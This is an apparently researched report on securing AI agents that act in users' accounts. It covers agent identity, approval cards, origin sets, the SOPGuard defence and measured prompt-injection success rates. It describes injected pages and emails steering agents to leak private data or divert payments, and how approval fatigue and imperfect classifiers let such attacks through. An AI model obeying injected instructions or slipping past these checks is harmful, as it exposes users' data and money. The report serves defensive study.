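### The user's identity or the agent's own

In most of these arrangements, the agent acts as the user. On the supplier's portal, every action appears under the bookkeeper's account, whether the bookkeeper or the agent took it. The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and permissions, as some firms already do for their backup programs.

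An agent that uses the user's identity starts with all of the user's permissions, so someone has to remove the ones it doesn't need. If the agent has its own account instead, it starts with no permissions and someone has to grant each one. People tend to skip both jobs. They notice when they haven't granted a permission the agent needs, because it can't work, but they may not notice that an agent has too much access.

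The clearest argument for giving an agent a separate identity is that a service logs whatever the agent does in the bookkeeper's account under her name. 1Password adds each approved login to the item's usage history, so she could show that an agent had received the login that morning, but not whether she or the agent had changed a supplier's bank details. Some agents identify themselves to sites by signing their web requests, but the signature shows which company's agent is visiting, not which user it works for.

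A separate identity is also easier to revoke. James (2026), in *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, reports that when Anthropic ended Claude sessions that infostealers had copied, it also signed out the customers. This was necessary because the thief and the customer were using the same session. The bookkeeper would have a similar problem if she shared her mail password with an agent and then had to change it. If the agent had its own account, her employer could disable that account while she kept working.

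But an agent with its own identity can become a confused deputy inside the firm. Suppose an office shares one agent that has access to both invoices and payroll. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see payroll could ask the agent what a colleague earns. If the agent were signed in as the worker, the payroll system would block the request. Because the agent uses its own account, the system allows it, and the salary stays private only if the agent decides not to share it.

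Anthropic says the answer may be "a blend of the two". Cowork's local design partly does this, since the virtual machine receives a token that has fewer powers and lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own.

A fuller version would identify both the agent and the person it is acting for in every request. The accounting system would then allow only what both the agent and the bookkeeper are permitted to do. The warehouse worker couldn't get payroll data through the agent, because he lacks permission even though the agent has it. The log would record both names, and the firm could revoke either one's access. This would work across a whole office only if the mail provider, the accounting system and every supplier's portal accepted the same kind of credential.

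NIST has begun work on standards for this. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). The center asked companies how they identify agents, decide what each may do and audit the results. It also asked about non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action. Agents that act under a user's identity undermine this, because the bookkeeper could truthfully deny making a change recorded under her name.

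The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how to identify agents, verify their identity and control what they may do. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI" for "super intelligence"), still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST had published a summary of the responses but had not yet drafted a project description.

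## How far do approvals, site limits and injection defences reduce the risk?

Once an agent has signed in, hiding the password from it does little to limit what it can do in the account, so the user relies on other safeguards. The software can ask for her approval before the agent acts, and it can restrict which sites the agent visits or moves data between. The developer can also make the model and the filters around it better at resisting injected instructions.

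### How often people say yes

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company says people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a careful user would approve most requests. The 93% figure therefore doesn't mean that users were usually wrong. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be more useful, but Anthropic doesn't give it. The 93% does help explain why attention fades, because someone who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row will probably expect the next one to be harmless too.

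Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user is watching and can recognise when something has gone wrong. A bookkeeper whose agent works in the cloud overnight isn't watching, and Willison, quoted by VentureBeat, thinks it is unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

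Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text the model receives, including any text hidden on the page. The firm expects this to work for short passages, but thinks people would accept long documents without reading them, which it calls "security theater".

Anthropic has therefore given Claude Code an auto mode, in which a classifier checks whether an action is safe enough to run without asking the user. Anthropic says the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviours, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. That figure doesn't cover attacks by outsiders.

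### Duet's approval card

Claude Duet asks the user before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a message that may be sensitive. The request appears on a card showing the proposed action, its destination, its content and any recipients. Anthropic keeps the card outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can trigger an approval. An automated check, also outside the model doing the task, assesses whether the action matches what the user wanted, as Help Net Security reports.

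In the earlier example, an email tells the bookkeeper's agent to send payroll files to an outside address. Even if the agent complied, the check might block the message, because the bookkeeper had asked only for invoices. If the check missed it, she would see a card showing a payroll file and an unfamiliar address, and would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

Duet has another classifier that looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages and browser uploads. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. Duet needs the user's explicit consent to share health or financial details, although telling Duet to send them can count as consent. Anthropic says the classifier may miss some sensitive information and block some harmless messages.

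An approval prompt would help less if an attacker used a fake invoice to get the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The prompt could show the new account number, but a bookkeeper who checked it against the invoice would find the same number, because the attacker wrote the invoice. To catch the fraud, she would have to call the supplier on a phone number she already had.

The intent check has a similar limit, because it can only compare an action with the information it has about what the user wants. Hossen gave his server a correct list of what the user had authorised, but Duet has to infer this from the user's instructions. If an attacker persuades the user to paste in a malicious prompt, as in Anthropic's phishing test, the resulting action will match the user's stated request.

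### The user who chose "allow always"

An approval can also cover more than the user realises. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help him sell items on Facebook Marketplace. He then complained publicly that it had given someone his home address for a sale he had never agreed to.

Robb later explained that he had given Muse permission. The agent had written a message template that included the pickup address, and he assumed it would check with him before sending the message. But he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent it to "everyone that gave me an offer", according to Engadget.

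Muse did what its settings allowed, and no attacker was involved. Robb had seen one message, but his approval also covered later messages to people he hadn't yet heard from. A permission limited to one buyer, or to messages without an address, would have saved him some prompts without exposing where he lived.

### Which actions merit a prompt every time

Browser agents differ in which actions they ask users to confirm. *Agentic Browser Security*, a comparison of seven agents by the cloud security company Wiz at the end of 2025, reports that Chrome asks before payments, messages and visits to sensitive sites, while Claude in Chrome asks before publishing or sharing data. Dia, another browser with an AI assistant, asks the user to review everything it writes into a form or draft. Comet and Brave's Leo ask only when a detector flags an action, so the user isn't asked if the detector misses an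 attack.

Duet needs the user's approval every time it takes certain actions, including making payments and creating accounts, even in routines that run in the background. It is not allowed to trade securities, move money between bank accounts or access someone else's account, even if the user approves.

The best candidates for a prompt every time are actions that are hard to undo or that give someone else money, private data or lasting access:

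- making a payment, or changing where money goes, such as a supplier's bank details
- approving an outside application, registering a webhook, sharing a file or setting up mail forwarding
- creating an account, or changing a password or recovery address
- sending private data to a new recipient or site
- deleting something permanently

An agent usually doesn't need approval to read, search or draft, as long as it can't send the results anywhere new. The bookkeeper's agent could then download five invoices and draft five bills without interrupting her, and ask once before paying them. A request to change a supplier's bank details would be unusual, so she would be more likely to read it carefully.

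### Blocklists and Agent Origin Sets

A blocklist names sites that an agent may not open. According to Wiz, Claude in Chrome and Opera's Neon browser blocked banking sites by default at the end of 2025. If software outside the model enforces the list, an agent hijacked by injected text can't open those sites.

But no one can list every hostile page, and hostile text also arrives through sites people need, such as webmail. Email accounts are among the most valuable to an attacker, yet blocking them would make an agent useless for much office work. If the bookkeeper wanted help reconciling bank statements, she would have to unblock her bank too.

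Dia's rule was stricter and barred its assistant from visiting new sites on its own. This prevents an injected instruction from sending the agent to another site, but it also keeps the agent from moving between suppliers' portals.

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets instead limit the agent to sites relevant to the current task. For the invoice job, a sensible set would contain the firm's webmail, the five supplier portals and the accounting system. An instruction to open the bookkeeper's bank, or to send data to the attacker's website, would then fail.

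The agent can still carry data between the seven sites in the set. A hostile page on one supplier's portal could contain instructions to copy an email into that portal's contact form, and every site involved would be on the list. If a model could add sites after reading a hostile page, instructions on that page might also lead it to add the wrong one.

Wiz lists Origin Sets among Chrome's defaults at the end of 2025. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read embedded pages from other origins. Their tests don't show whether Origin Sets allowed those pages or didn't apply to the features tested.

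### Trail of Bits' origin rule

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter limit. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat and use it to decide where the agent could send requests.

- With no origins on the list, it could send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it could send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it could send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

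Each file would count as a separate origin. A web search would count as several origins because its results come from many sites, so the agent could search only while the list was empty.

The table applies this rule to one supplier's invoice.

| Step | Origins already in the chat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the firm's mail for the notice | None | Allowed |
| Search the web for the supplier's portal | Mail | Refused |
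| Open the portal | Mail | Refused |
| Start a new chat, open the portal and download the invoice | None, then the portal | Allowed |
| Read the number, date, tax and total | The portal and the file | Allowed, because reading sends no request |
| Enter the bill in the accounting system | The portal and the file | Refused |

In a single chat, the job would stop after the first step. The bookkeeper could instead use seven chats, one for each account, and type the figures into the accounting chat herself. Her typing wouldn't count as another origin, because the rule adds only files and pages to the list. But giving the accounting chat an invoice file would add a second origin, so she would also have to attach each invoice to its bill herself. She would then be doing much of the work she wanted to hand over.

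The rule would have stopped the attack in which Trail of Bits took a user's name from another site, because once the agent had read the attacker's page, it couldn't have opened the service where she was signed in. It wouldn't stop an email from making the agent forward payroll files from the same mailbox, because every request would go to one origin. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research.

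### How often agents carry data between sites

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, developed a less restrictive approach that tracks individual pieces of data and asks the user before the agent moves them to another site. They first built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often agents move data between sites without permission.

In each attack run, the agent first did an ordinary task on a page containing invented private information, such as an email account or pharmacy record. It then did another on a page from a different origin, where the attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information. The researchers combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, such as Reddit posts and Google Forms. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so their rates leave out partial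 leaks.

| Agent and model | Test | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Handwritten attacks | 99 of 150 runs |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Handwritten attacks | 92 of 150 runs |
| BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 | Handwritten attacks | 3% to 100%, depending on the two sites |
| BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 | Attacks refined by another model | 31% to 100%, depending on the two sites |
| BrowserOS with three models | No attack, pages visited one after another | None |
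| BrowserOS with three models | No attack, private page embedded in the other | 100% |

The researchers automated their tests of BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, so they could run 100 for each pair of sites. They had to test Atlas and Comet by hand, which limited them to three runs per pair.

Atlas leaked the data far more often to a Google Form (29 of 30 runs) than to a GitHub page (12 of 30). The attacker controlled the entire form, and people expect forms to ask for information. On GitHub the attacker could post only an issue or a comment.

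Refining the attack also made it more effective. BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leaked information from a recruitment site to Reddit in 3% of runs when the attack's instructions were handwritten, and in 49% after another model had repeatedly tested and rewritten them.

The 100% rate without an attack comes from an unusual setup. The user asked the agent to summarise everything on a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. A private page was embedded there, and the agent included it in the summary, as the request seemed to require. When the agent visited ordinary pages in sequence, it didn't leak anything unless the researchers had added an attack.

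### SOPGuard

The team then added its defence, SOPGuard, to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for its origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a total, the model identifies which stored items it used. The new item receives their labels.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
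4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

A simpler system could label everything the agent writes with every site it has visited. But if the bookkeeper had checked her mail earlier, that system would raise an alarm even when the agent wrote something based only on the accounting system. Wang and colleagues found that this method produced inaccurate labels, which would cause many unnecessary prompts.

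SOPGuard avoids most of these false alarms by relying on the model to label where information came from. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with information from two to ten origins, where a score of 1 means the model's labels perfectly matched those chosen by people. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so the defence may work less well with weaker models.

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations in the main tests, with or without an attack. There was no statistically significant loss of usefulness on three existing sets of web tasks and 100 cross-site tasks created for the study. On Mind2Web, one of the existing sets, the score with GPT-5.4 went from 0.328 to 0.324. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra calls to the model cost money.

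Wang and colleagues tried to defeat SOPGuard with instructions that also told the model to label the stolen data as coming from the current page. In a sample of 100 cases, handwritten instructions barely increased violations. Instructions refined by another model increased them slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers accept that a stronger attack may exist.

The result of zero violations also depends on how a violation is defined. A transfer counts as authorised if the user approves it, even if approving it was a mistake. SOPGuard therefore depends on the user reading its warnings carefully.

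In the invoice job, if the agent copied four figures from each of five invoices, one field at a time, the bookkeeper could see twenty warnings about transfers she wanted. A fraudulent change of bank details would produce another warning naming the same two sites. If she gave the agent permanent permission to copy from the portal to the accounting system, that permission would cover the fraudulent change too.

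Some attacks don't involve moving text. An agent that clicks "approve" on an attacker's access request, as in Hossen's experiment, types nothing that SOPGuard could label, so the service would still need its own check for that action.

### How often injected instructions succeed

Anthropic's reported success rates for prompt injection attacks on its browser agents fell sharply during 2025, though it changed its tests over that period, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When it began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By the release of Opus 4.5 later that year, the rates were 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. The company still described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

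Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives more recent figures. Anthropic tested four models in Cowork on 110 browser tasks, with ten attack attempts per task. Anthropic designed the tasks so that the agent always encountered the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

| Model | Success without safeguards | Tasks with at least one success | Success with auto mode | Tasks with at least one success |
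|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Auto mode combines two filters. One scans pages and tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. An attacker has to get past both to succeed. Cowork always uses the first filter, so its users never run the agent in the unprotected form shown in the table.

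The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt were independent, a true success rate of 0.27% would produce no successes in 1,100 attempts about 5% of the time. The attempts cover only 110 tasks, with ten attempts at each, so they are weaker evidence than 1,100 separate tests would be. The table doesn't show how often auto mode blocks legitimate work.

A bigger reason for caution is that Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who designed an attack for Fable 5.1 with auto mode might do better.

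A low success rate may mean only that the attacks were weak, as Anthropic's coding tests show. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding tasks, and it succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. A stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same tasks. Scanning for injected instructions reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on every task. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically generous to the attacker, because it had trained on the same tasks and had 200 attempts at each. The test also didn't use the full auto mode.

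When another safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, Anthropic's products can pass the request to an older model than the one the user chose. In the browser tests without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after such a switch. Anthropic checked all the successful attacks and judged them low in severity.

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode, compared with a 3.7% success rate without it. The headline went further than that evidence supports. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

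Scanning for hostile text without interrupting ordinary work is difficult. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on hostile and harmless pages. WebSentinel, which some of the same researchers helped develop, was one of the best at catching attacks, missing no more than 1% of hostile pages. But it also flagged 6% of harmless GitHub pages and 44% of harmless Google Forms. If the bookkeeper opened 100 harmless pages a day, she would get about six false alarms even at the lower rate. Another detector, BrowseSafe, missed between 41% and 64% of hostile pages.

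### What happens after many encounters

A small chance of failure can become a large one if an agent meets many attacks. If each hostile encounter has a probability p of succeeding, and each is independent of the others, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The part in brackets is the chance that the agent resists one attack. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that it resists all n attacks.

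| Success rate per encounter | After 10 encounters | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that a single attack attempt against Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier failures, the success rate was about 5% to 6%. These figures came from a Gray Swan test of agents in general, not browser agents in particular. The rate after 100 attempts is lower than the 9.5% in the table, although rounding the 0.1% figure could explain much of the difference.

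In practice, some attacks work repeatedly against the same model and others nearly always fail, so attempts aren't independent. In tests of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, attackers had ten attempts at each of 110 tasks and succeeded in 2.64% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have succeeded at least once on about 26 tasks, but they did so on only 10.

This can make the formula too pessimistic for a user who keeps meeting the same weak attack. If an agent has ignored it 100 times, the next copy will probably fail too. But the formula can also be too optimistic, because criminals can test an attack on their own copy of the agent and send out only a version that works. An average success rate of 0.1% understates the risk to someone who receives a prompt like the one in Anthropic's phishing test, which worked almost every time.

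Most pages aren't hostile, and n counts only those that are. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, an agent that read 1,000 pages would meet about one attack. At a success rate of 0.1%, its total risk would be about 0.1%, rather than the 63% it would face if every page were hostile. No one knows the real share of hostile pages, and it will differ between a supplier's portal and a public forum.

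Even a low risk to each person can produce many victims, because an attacker can send the same email to a million people whose agents read their mail. If the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 agents would follow the email's instructions.

### The same rate in a more powerful account

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack would do. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do if it failed or an attacker hijacked it. Anthropic says better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, while the blast radius keeps growing as companies give agents more access.

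Suppose the bookkeeper's agent can only draft bills, and a false draft costs the firm $40 of her time to find and remove. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, the average loss is 4 cents per attempted attack. If the agent can also pay bills, and a successful attack diverts $40,000, the average loss at the same success rate is $40. The success rate would have to fall to one in a million to bring the average back to 4 cents.
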